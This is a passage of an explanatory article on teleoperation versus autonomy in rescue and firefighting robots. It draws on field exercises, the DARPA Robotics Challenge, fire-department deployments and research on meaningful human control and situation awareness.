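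People with autonomy also spent about half of the run talking to the mission commander, compared with a third for those without it. Two of the three barely used the autonomy, so it may not be what freed their attention for talking. The three also worked on the map and written situation report only seven times in total, compared with 37 in the other group, so they may have passed on by radio what the others wrote down.

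### Why the firefighters took back control

Kruijff and colleagues mainly blame a lack of transparency. The robot often failed to carry out an action, or stopped partway through, without giving the operator adequate feedback. They argue that an operator who is unsure what to expect from a robot will go back to teleoperation, whatever the robot can do by itself. In their view, operators have to understand the robot before they can trust it, and have to trust it before they will use its autonomy. Larochelle and colleagues name reliability as well as trust and transparency.

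We can't tell from the exercise which of these explanations is right. At about five metres, the route became harder and many more objects came into view. The operators may have taken over because the navigation software was slow or failed among the obstacles, or because they wanted to look at the wrecked cars from several sides, which is tedious to do by marking points. Either reason would have applied even if the robot had explained its behaviour perfectly.

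A rough calculation shows how the explanations fit together. Suppose that setting a destination takes s seconds, that the robot fails on the way with probability p, and that the operator needs r seconds to notice a failure and sort it out. Delegating a stretch of d metres then costs s + p · r seconds of attention on average. Driving it by hand at speed v costs d/v. Delegation therefore saves attention only if

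d > v · (s + p · r)

An operator might drive at 0.2 m/s and need 5 seconds to set a destination. If the robot fails one time in five and each failure takes 30 seconds to sort out, delegation is worthwhile on any stretch longer than 2.2 metres. If it fails half the time and gives so little feedback that each failure takes a minute to sort out, the stretch has to be longer than 7 metres. A 25-metre tunnel full of pallets and cars has few clear stretches of that length, especially for someone who wants to stop and look at each car.

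Unreliable software increases p, and poor transparency increases r. Operators with little training take longer to set destinations and to deal with failures. During a search, d stays short when there is something to inspect every few metres. Based on these illustrative numbers, improving only one of these factors may not be enough to change what crews do.

The calculation also assumes that the operator looks away while the robot drives. An operator who doesn't trust the robot will watch it the whole way, so delegation saves no attention. This is the best argument for Kruijff and colleagues' view that capability alone won't persuade crews. However, operators can also learn to trust a robot by seeing it succeed repeatedly, so better navigation would probably have helped even without better explanations.

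Laursen reports in *Robot to Human* that the robot's drivers spoke at a higher pitch, a sign of stress, during several of the tunnel tests, and that members of some teams interfered with each other's radio messages. Kruijff, who consulted on the experiment, told Laursen that the drivers should have concentrated more on the search for victims. That criticism assumes that the robot could have managed the route without them. If the robot kept failing among the obstacles, they had good reason to drive.

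### At real disasters

The same article reports a similar case from the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, where a driver refused to use a ground robot's autonomous navigation and got the robot tangled in its own network cable. Kruijff and colleagues also mention Fukushima as an example of people not accepting a robot's autonomy, based on a conversation with Tadokoro. He was one of the researchers behind the early Japanese work on automatic flippers.

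The tangled cable doesn't show that the robot would have done better by itself. Robots need cables in such buildings because thick concrete walls block radio signals, and a cable restricts where a robot can go. If a robot passes a pillar on the left and returns on the other side, the cable wraps around the pillar. Navigation software that accounts for only the robot's body might choose that route because it is shorter. The driver may have distrusted the software for a good reason and then made a mistake. The account is also second-hand and describes only one incident, so it is weak evidence of why operators at Fukushima drove by hand.

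At other disasters, operators could not choose to use the robot's autonomy because it was not available. In June 2012, the Italian fire corps asked the NIFTi team to inspect historical buildings in Mirandola, a town that two earthquakes had damaged. *Designing, developing, and deploying systems to support human–robot teams in disaster response* (Kruijff, Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues, 2014) describes the four-day mission that followed in July. The project was developing software to set the robot's flippers, plan routes over stairs and suggest where to look next. But the team took only some of the project's functions to Mirandola and concentrated on the robust ones: controlling the robot, sending video and building three-dimensional maps. At the German chemical plant, the radio link made the research software unusable.

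In Mirandola, the robot's operator and the drone's pilot were both mentally overloaded. The robot's operator could rest briefly between driving and looking, because the robot stayed still when parked. The drone had some automatic flight control, but conditions were so difficult that its pilot had to attend to it constantly.

The drone crew lacked a quite modest form of autonomy: a drone that could hover and turn on the spot by itself. One crew member, who watched the drone's video through display glasses, soon wanted to look left and right, which this would have allowed. For the ground robot, the team found it very useful to have a camera on a short mast that showed the robot from behind. The camera view made it easier to teleoperate the robot through tight spaces, but none of the driving was automated.

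Rescue workers can also come to accept robots without accepting their autonomy. Local crews in Mirandola were sceptical until they saw what information the robots could provide. After the troubled first trial in January 2011, a reporter asked the head of Dortmund's fire brigade whether such robots would ever play a part in disaster response, and he answered, "No ... At least not in my lifetime." After a second exercise that summer, he expected a first deployment in the foreseeable future. The robots in that exercise had better maps and images, but operators teleoperated them throughout.

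### A contest that should have rewarded autonomy

Firefighters can hardly be expected to trust a robot they first see on the day of an exercise. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, most operators had helped to develop their robots, so the contest shows what people do when they know their robot well. At the 2015 finals, the robots, many of them humanoid, drove a vehicle, walked through a door, turned a valve, cut a hole in a wall and crossed rubble.

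The organisers degraded the radio link during some tasks to favour teams whose robots could do more on their own. One link carried only about 9,600 bits per second. At that rate, a 50-kilobyte camera image would take 42 seconds to arrive, so operators could not have steered by video.

Boston Engineering, which led a team of independent researchers at the event, compared how 20 teams controlled their robots. The researchers sorted the methods by how much the operator had to do. For walking, the operator might:

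- mark a destination and let the software work out the footsteps
- give a direction, or a direction and a number of steps
- place each footstep by hand

They sorted control of the robots' arms similarly, from starting a prepared movement with one click to setting every joint separately.

They found that a team's success did not depend on how much autonomy it used. Only some of the best teams relied on it heavily, and only some successful teams had adapted their methods to the poor radio link.

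Of the interface techniques that the researchers compared, only simulating movements before the robot carried them out made a statistically significant difference. The operator moved a virtual robot into position on the screen and watched the planned movement from several angles before sending it to the real robot. Well-trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as teams that did not.

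This kind of preview addresses the problem in the NIFTi tunnel because the operator can see and reject a movement before the robot makes it, and so needs much less trust to leave the details to the robot. It suits a humanoid robot, which might fall over if it brushes against a door frame. A tracked robot usually survives such a bump, so previewing every movement might take its operator more time than it saves.

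The study only observed what teams chose to do, and the figure of 2.5 combines training with simulation. A team with enough time to train thoroughly probably also had time to build a good simulator. Each team also presumably chose the level of autonomy that worked best on its own robot. A team with poor walking software that does well by placing every footstep by hand could still benefit from better software. The finding still counts against the idea that crews would do better simply by using more autonomy.

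The researchers also predicted the teams' scores from their interfaces, strategy and training. These predictions were within one point of the true score in 71% of cases, compared with 45% for the teams' own predictions and 31% for random guesses. Even the people who had built the robots often misjudged their own scores. A fire crew with a few hours of training is much less able to judge when its robot can operate alone.

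### Operators who learned to delegate

The clearest case of operators handing over control comes from the human-robot team that searched the outdoor site in Brisbane. Its missions followed the model of a later DARPA contest, the Subterranean Challenge, in which teams of robots searched underground sites. Robinson and colleagues interviewed the operators, who said they moved over time from closely managing the robots to trusting their autonomy.

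One operator recalled moments when stepping in would certainly have saved time, though the robots still did the job before the run ended. The operators had learned to tolerate choices that looked inefficient, and sometimes illogical, because the results were often good enough.

They had also seen their own interventions do harm. During a run in a cave, taking over from the autonomous software caused robots to roll over and damaged them. In Brisbane, though, an operator got the robots through the narrow gap when they had trouble by themselves. Incidents like these can shape an operator's trust, but they don't show how often each kind occurs.

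Several conditions that favoured delegation in Brisbane were missing in the NIFTi tunnel. The Brisbane operators were experts with long experience of the system. They also had three or four robots to look after, so driving one by hand meant neglecting the others. In the tunnel, each operator had a single ground robot, which would only have stood still while they did something else. The distances also differed, and delegation saves the most attention when a robot exploring a large site can cover long stretches between decisions.

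The experiment also seems to have increased at least one operator's trust in the robots. In the runs where the operators could not direct the robots, they had to watch them act alone. When asked afterwards whether they would work differently, one operator said "I might rely on the autonomy a bit more" and added that these runs had shown the robots to be "more capable than I gave them credit for".

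*Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (2022) describes plans for a system that adjusts its level of autonomy to how much the operator trusts the robot's skills. The levels would range from teleoperation, through assistance functions like those in cars, to handing over whole tasks. The screen would show what the robot perceives, how it reaches its decisions and what it expects to happen, to build trust without adding to the operator's mental load.

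A system like this would avoid forcing autonomy on someone who doesn't want it. But if it always gives a distrustful operator teleoperation, they will never see the robot succeed by itself and may never come to trust it. A crew could prevent this by doing some training runs with the controls switched off, as the operators in Brisbane did. The training site would have to be realistic, because trust gained on a clean floor could be misplaced on rubble.

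### Fire departments in 2026

New York's fire department has two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots. According to Fire Apparatus Magazine's *Fire Departments Adopt Robotic Technologies for Their Operations*, one carries cameras and a sensor and the other has an arm. Vision Systems Design's *FDNY to Place Two Boston Dynamics "Spot" Robots in Service* (2022) reported that firefighters would control both robots remotely, although Spot can also operate autonomously. ABC7 New York's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting*, by contrast, describes the department's equipment as having "remarkable autonomous capabilities".

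New York's firefighters leave part of the movement to Spot's software whenever they use the robot, because the software places the feet even under remote control. They need no persuading, since they have no practical alternative and still decide where the robot goes. Operators have few reasons to take back control from this kind of autonomy.

The department has had little chance to learn what else the robots can do in an emergency. ABC7 New York reported in February 2026 that the robots had gone to only one emergency since their introduction in 2022, a deadly garage collapse in Lower Manhattan in 2023. In a news report that Boston Dynamics reproduces, the department's chief of operations said the robotics unit sent back video from inside the building and then flew drones in. He described the benefit as an early look inside a building too unstable for people, and did not mention the robot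 finding its own way.

Deployments are so rare that operators must get almost all their experience from training, and cost limits how many crews get it. Fire Apparatus Magazine's *Intelligent Robots* notes that some departments can't afford to buy and maintain robots, and that large, heavy machines are hard to store and transport in cities. A department with one robot and a few trained operators may sensibly spend its practice time on driving, since someone must be able to drive the robot back when the software fails.

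The Los Angeles fire department uses robots for a different job, firefighting. It bought a Thermite RS3, according to a manufacturer's press release quoted in the forum thread *LA City FD Robot*. In Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026), Richard Diede writes that the department values its robots most for letting it fight a fire without sending crews into places they might not survive. Teleoperation already provides that benefit in full, because the crew is out of danger whether a person or the robot steers.

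Autonomous driving is also less useful for a robot that mainly sprays water, because the robot may drive a short distance and then stay in one place for a long time. If it pulls a hose, the hose restricts its route back much as a cable would. Help with aiming the water might save the operator more work than help with steering.

Uncrewed Systems Technology describes the Wolf R1, a firefighting robot whose maker envisages giving it more autonomy. Software would analyse the surroundings and recommend what to do next, and a firefighter would press a button to choose an action for the robot to carry out by itself. For now, its four cameras mainly serve a remote driver, but the maker expects them to support autonomy in the near future. The operator would then make the decisions without having to steer. However, the NIFTi operators could also send their robot to a point with little effort, and they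 stopped doing so once the route became difficult.

New York's fire department seems more interested in information. DRONELIFE (2026) reports that Mike Leo, a captain in the department, told a conference in March 2026 about combining data from drones, ground robots and other machines to get a fuller picture of an incident. Innovate Energy Now's *FDNY's Robotics Program* adds that he was keen to have laser scanners and software that builds a map as the robot moves. The NIFTi team took the same kind of mapping to Mirandola. An operator can use a map while still controlling the robot, and an error in the map won't make the robot hit a wall. A robot also needs a good map before it can find its own way, so a department that buys mapping to get a better picture would already have part of what autonomous driving requires.

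## Does the operator still have meaningful control?

A firefighter steering Spot leaves every footstep to its software, but few people would say the firefighter has lost control of the robot. It is less clear whether an operator still has control when the robot also chooses the route or takes over the driving without the operator's permission.

Philosophers and lawyers call this meaningful human control. A system is under such control when it responds to human reasons and a person who understands it can answer for its acts. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments accepted the principle without agreeing on what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed an account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that they think applies wherever life and physical safety are at stake.

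### Reasons and responsibility

Their account has two conditions, tracking and tracing. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to change with the human reasons that matter in the situation, and with the facts behind them. A system that does the right thing today still fails this condition if it would act the same way when the reasons were different.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It succeeded only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. The Birmingham switcher has a similar flaw, because it responds to slow progress whatever the operator's reason for going slowly, which can lead to a conflict for control.

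Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. For example, a robot's developers may know that its laser misses holes in the floor but assume that the crew will watch for them. The crew may accept responsibility for the robot but believe that it stops for every danger. Nobody then meets both requirements, although everyone acted in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap.

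Neither condition refers specifically to the operator. The relevant reasons may be those of a designer or a legislator, so a robot could be under meaningful human control while its operator has very little control. A person can also be "in the loop" but lack the information, options or mental capacity to respond properly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't count that as meaningful control.

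### Four questions to ask about a robot

The two conditions lead to four practical questions about the operator: whether they know the current mode, can foresee the robot's next action, would have time to stop it, and have the authority to do so. The table applies these questions to three kinds of robot.

| Question | Robot that guards against collisions | Robot that climbs by itself | Robot that takes over the driving |
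|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the mode? | Only if the screen makes it obvious, since the robot drives normally until it brakes | Usually, if the operator started the climb | Often only once an alarm or message announces the change |
| Foresees the next action? | Yes, for obstacles the sensors detect | Mostly on regular stairs, less on rubble | Only by knowing its destination and its rule for switching |
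| Has time to stop it? | Seldom needs to, because the guard can only slow or stop the robot | Not if the robot slips or tips | Usually, if the operator is watching |
| Has the authority? | Yes, if there is a way to switch the guard off | Yes, but stopping halfway may be unsafe | Yes, but the robot may take control again |

The guard does best because it can only hold the robot back. It resembles the aircraft collision-avoidance systems that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss. Pilots normally defer to such a system in a split-second emergency, though they can override it. They are also supposed to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they should. If the designers made that check impossible or unduly difficult, some of the responsibility moves to them.

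Before a mission, a rescue crew could similarly check which dangers the guard misses by driving the robot towards a hanging cable and the top of a staircase, with someone ready to catch it. The comparison with aircraft is limited, because stopping is usually safe for a robot on a flat floor but not for one under a ceiling that is about to fall. When stopping is dangerous, the operator needs to be able to switch the guard off quickly.

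Whether there is time to stop the robot depends on its speed. The operator can prevent an accident only if

D > v · t + b

where D is the distance at which the hazard becomes visible, v is the robot's speed, t is the time the operator needs to notice and respond (including the delay of the radio link), and b is the braking distance. Suppose a hazard appears 1.5 metres ahead of a robot that drives itself at 0.5 m/s and needs 0.25 metres to brake. An operator who is watching and needs two seconds stops it after 1.25 metres. One who is busy with another picture and needs five seconds would stop it after 2.75 metres, which is too late. At 0.2 m/s, the same busy operator stops it after about 1.04 metres. Slowing the robot down can therefore give an operator control that a stop button alone doesn't.

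On stairs, a robot can fall faster than anyone can react, even if it climbs slowly. The operator's control then lies mainly in earlier decisions, such as whether to send the robot up at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of control as meaningful. They compare it to drunk driving, where the driver's responsibility goes back to the decision to drink. For example, if Spot loses its radio link on stairs, the operator can't intervene, but someone who knew how it would behave and chose to leave that behaviour on can answer for it.

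A robot that takes over the driving raises the most doubts, especially about what it will do next. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a firefighting system called TEAMS that proposes and explains intermediate destinations and drives to them by itself. An operator who sees the next destination has a chance to object before the robot gets there. The system is also meant for smoke and darkness, where an operator steering by camera can't foresee much either.

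### Does handing over the driving reduce awareness?

An operator needs situation awareness to know which mode the robot is in and predict what it will do next. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how this awareness depends on whether the operator or the robot decides when to switch modes. Participants took a robot through a simulated office while doing a secondary task, either driving it by remote control or monitoring it while it drove itself.

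Compared with human-initiated switching, robot-initiated switching made the work more efficient and lowered the workload, but it reduced situation awareness. In the Birmingham simulation, Chiou and colleagues also recorded lower workload scores when the robot did the switching.

However, this experiment measured only perceived awareness, and someone who makes every switch may feel better informed without being so. A stronger test would have been to pause the simulation and ask participants where the robot was and what it would do next. The loss of awareness is still plausible, because people have less reason to watch the robot when they don't decide when to switch.

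*Communication between Teammates in Urban Search and Rescue* (Bartlett, 2015), a master's thesis at Arizona State University, seems to suggest the opposite. Twenty pairs of people searched a damaged building in the computer game Minecraft. One person played the robot, and the other was the operator, who could not see the game and had to fill in a map from what the partner said. In the "remote" condition, the partner acted only on the operator's explicit directions. In the "intelligent" condition, the partner planned the search and moved freely.

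| Average per pair | Remote | Intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Team score, out of 38 | 17.5 | 22.6 |
| Rooms the operator marked correctly, out of 18 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Operator's workload, from 0 to 20 | 9.75 | 5.88 |
| Words the operator spoke | 938 | 231 |

The thesis's firmest result is the drop in the operator's workload with the intelligent robot. Its abstract also reports better situation awareness, measured by the rooms marked correctly, but chance alone would produce a difference this large about 30% of the time. Operators who numbered the rooms on their map marked 9.7 correctly, compared with 5.4 for those who didn't. Seven of the ten operators in the intelligent condition numbered the rooms, compared with four in the remote one. If the numbering itself helped, it would account for about half the difference between the conditions. The improvement in team score is also uncertain, because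 the score includes the rooms marked and the improvement was significant only after adjustment for spatial ability and employment.

*Revealing unexpected effects of rescue robots' team-membership in a virtual environment* (Horsch, Smets and colleagues, 2013), a Delft study, tested robots that behaved more like teammates. In the study, 38 pairs searched a virtual ruined office with a flying robot and a ground robot. One group used the robots only as tools and had a paper map. Another had an interactive map that showed where the robots were. For a third group, an experimenter also secretly played the robots' part in the teamwork.

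The pairs with the interactive map took longer to find three victims, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Horsch and colleagues think these robots raised mental workload because people had to attend to the map as well as the search, but they didn't measure workload. The number of messages in which the pairs shared information also fell, from 37 with the paper map to 32 with the interactive map and 20 with full teamwork.

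The results probably differ because more autonomy changed the operator's job in different ways. Bartlett's operators no longer had to work out each move, and the human acting as their robot knew what was worth reporting. The Delft participants still operated the robots and had an extra tool to use. A robot that drives well could therefore increase the operator's work if it adds messages and maps, while a worse driver could reduce it by reporting clearly. No current rescue robot was tested against Bartlett's human "robot", so his result shows what good reporting might achieve, but not what software achieves.

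The three studies also measured different kinds of awareness. Arie and colleagues asked people how aware they felt, Bartlett counted correctly marked rooms, and Horsch and colleagues checked whether two teammates gave the same answers about the mission. None of these measures directly tests whether the operator could predict the robot's next move. Bartlett's operators could have mapped the victims accurately without knowing which door the robot would go through next.

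### When the automation fails

Poor awareness matters most when the operator suddenly has to take over. Bartlett cites a 2004 study by Yanco in which rescue operators with more automation paid more attention to the robot's video but less to its location, and felt lost if they had to resume manual control.

Onnasch and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments from aviation, process control and other fields. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated the ranking with the results. A correlation of 1 means every step towards more automation improved performance, and −1 means every step made it worse. The average was 0.51 in routine work and −0.34 when the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. More automation also correlated with lower workload (−0.24) and poorer situation awareness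 (−0.29).

The results behind these averages vary widely. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), one of the two, found that people had better awareness and a lower workload when software selected among the options. But when software carried out the actions, people recovered less well after it failed. The kind of task given to software may therefore matter as much as the amount of automation.

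Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest trade-off where automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. There, the correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This would favour robots that draw maps and flag possible victims over robots that steer. However, only two of the experiments behind this comparison measured performance after a breakdown, so it is a weak basis for a design rule.

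Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the general finding applies to complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. They see little sign of the trade-off in those four or in their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, whose awareness improved with more automation.

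Their objection is best supported on awareness, which didn't fall in any of the four experiments in their table that measured it. It has less support on failures, because only one of the five experiments measured how well people took over the main task after a breakdown. It found no effect, but a single experiment can't rule one out.

For rescue robots, the student experiments may be more relevant than Jamieson and Skraaning's argument suggests. A firefighter who has practised with a robot for a few hours is more like a student who has just learned a task than a licensed plant operator. At least two of the 18 experiments also involved remotely controlled robots, and in both, awareness fell as automation increased. *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, one of the two, used a simulated robot arm. Awareness did not fall in two experiments with drones.

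Rescue robots also fail differently from the automation in many laboratory experiments, which works reliably and then stops without warning, catching people off guard. A robot in rubble may get stuck every few minutes, so its operator expects trouble and keeps watching, but the automation then saves the operator less effort. A ground robot, unlike an aircraft, can usually stand still while the operator works out where it is. Failures on a level floor are therefore probably less serious than the laboratory results suggest. On stairs, or with a fire approaching, the operator may not have time to work this out.

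### Measuring control in firefighting

In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) looked for ways to measure whether a design keeps people in control. They had in mind a robot that makes routine decisions itself and hands the operator those that could affect someone's welfare or rights, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to save a victim. The robot would identify these decisions from features such as the number of victims and the risk of collapse. The operator could take back any decision.

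The robot may misjudge a situation and keep a decision that it should have handed to the operator. Verhagen and colleagues count a hit when the operator steps in and a miss otherwise. Suppose the robot wrongly keeps ten decisions, and the operator takes back seven of them along with seven others that the robot could have kept. The hit rate is 70%, but only half of the interventions were necessary.

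To discuss such measures, they held a single online focus group of about 90 minutes with five experts from engineering, law, human factors and computer science, all of whom had published on meaningful human control. The experts responded to six deliberately provocative statements. The study involved no robots or firefighters, so it is evidence of what specialists think control means, not of how much control any operator has.

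The experts saw meaningful control as a matter of degree. They warned against judging it from one good or bad outcome, since a person in full control can still make a mistake. Two of them considered the hit rate much more important than unnecessary interventions. That seems right for a single decision, but unnecessary interventions also take time. An operator who took back every decision would have a perfect hit rate at first but would soon be as busy as someone driving by hand.

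Verhagen and colleagues propose a method for scoring tracing. It rates, in order, how much control the human and the robot exert, how involved the person is, how well the person understands and can interact with the robot, and how well the person understands their responsibility. Each running score can be no higher than the one before, so one low rating lowers the final score. In their example, an overloaded operator has running scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one has 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator scores worse but may be easier to help, because reducing the robot's messages could remove the one weakness, while the inexperienced operator needs training in several things.

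The score for the first link is the higher of the human's and the robot's. A robot doing nearly everything therefore doesn't in itself lower the result, as long as a person stays involved and understands it. This fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that a highly autonomous system can still be under human control.

A later experiment suggests that people prefer agents to have less autonomy in moral decisions. In Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, 72 people worked with software agents in simulated firefighting. Meaningful human control, trust and agreement with the agent were higher when the agent was less autonomous. People also took decisions back more often when the agent explained the possible consequences. Such explanations could help an operator notice when a robot has kept a decision that the operator should make.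 The experiment only tested who makes moral decisions, so an operator might still be happy to let the robot drive.

### The overloaded teleoperator

The four questions cover control over the robot's movements, but a rescue crew also needs control over the search. Teleoperation does well on all four because the operator knows the mode, gives every command, can let go of the joystick, and has no autonomous system competing for control. Yet an operator who is struggling to steer through a doorway may drive past a victim without noticing.

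All five of Verhagen and colleagues' experts thought that misses caused by overload showed a lack of meaningful control. One described such a case as "operator capacity being lower than their responsibility". They were discussing operators who supervise a robot, but the argument applies at least as well to those who drive one. According to research that Bartlett cites, operators spend about half their time working out the robot's situation rather than searching. Such an operator is formally in charge of everything but actually controls much less. Taking away the steering could therefore give them more control over what matters, even though they would command fewer things.

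Whether the operator still has meaningful control depends on how they use the attention that automation frees and on how often the automation fails. Suppose a teleoperator properly handles 60% of the important moments in a search, such as when a faint shape appears in a corner or a ceiling starts to sag. With a robot that drives itself, the operator handles 90% of them while the automation works, but only 30% when it fails and they have to take over. Automation then improves the overall result as long as it fails in fewer than half of those moments. If each extra miss during a failure does five times as much harm as a miss at other times, the limit drops to one in six.

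These percentages are invented. Experimenters could measure the real ones by comparing searches with and without the automation, making the automation fail at moments the operators couldn't predict, and counting how many victims and dangers they dealt with in time.
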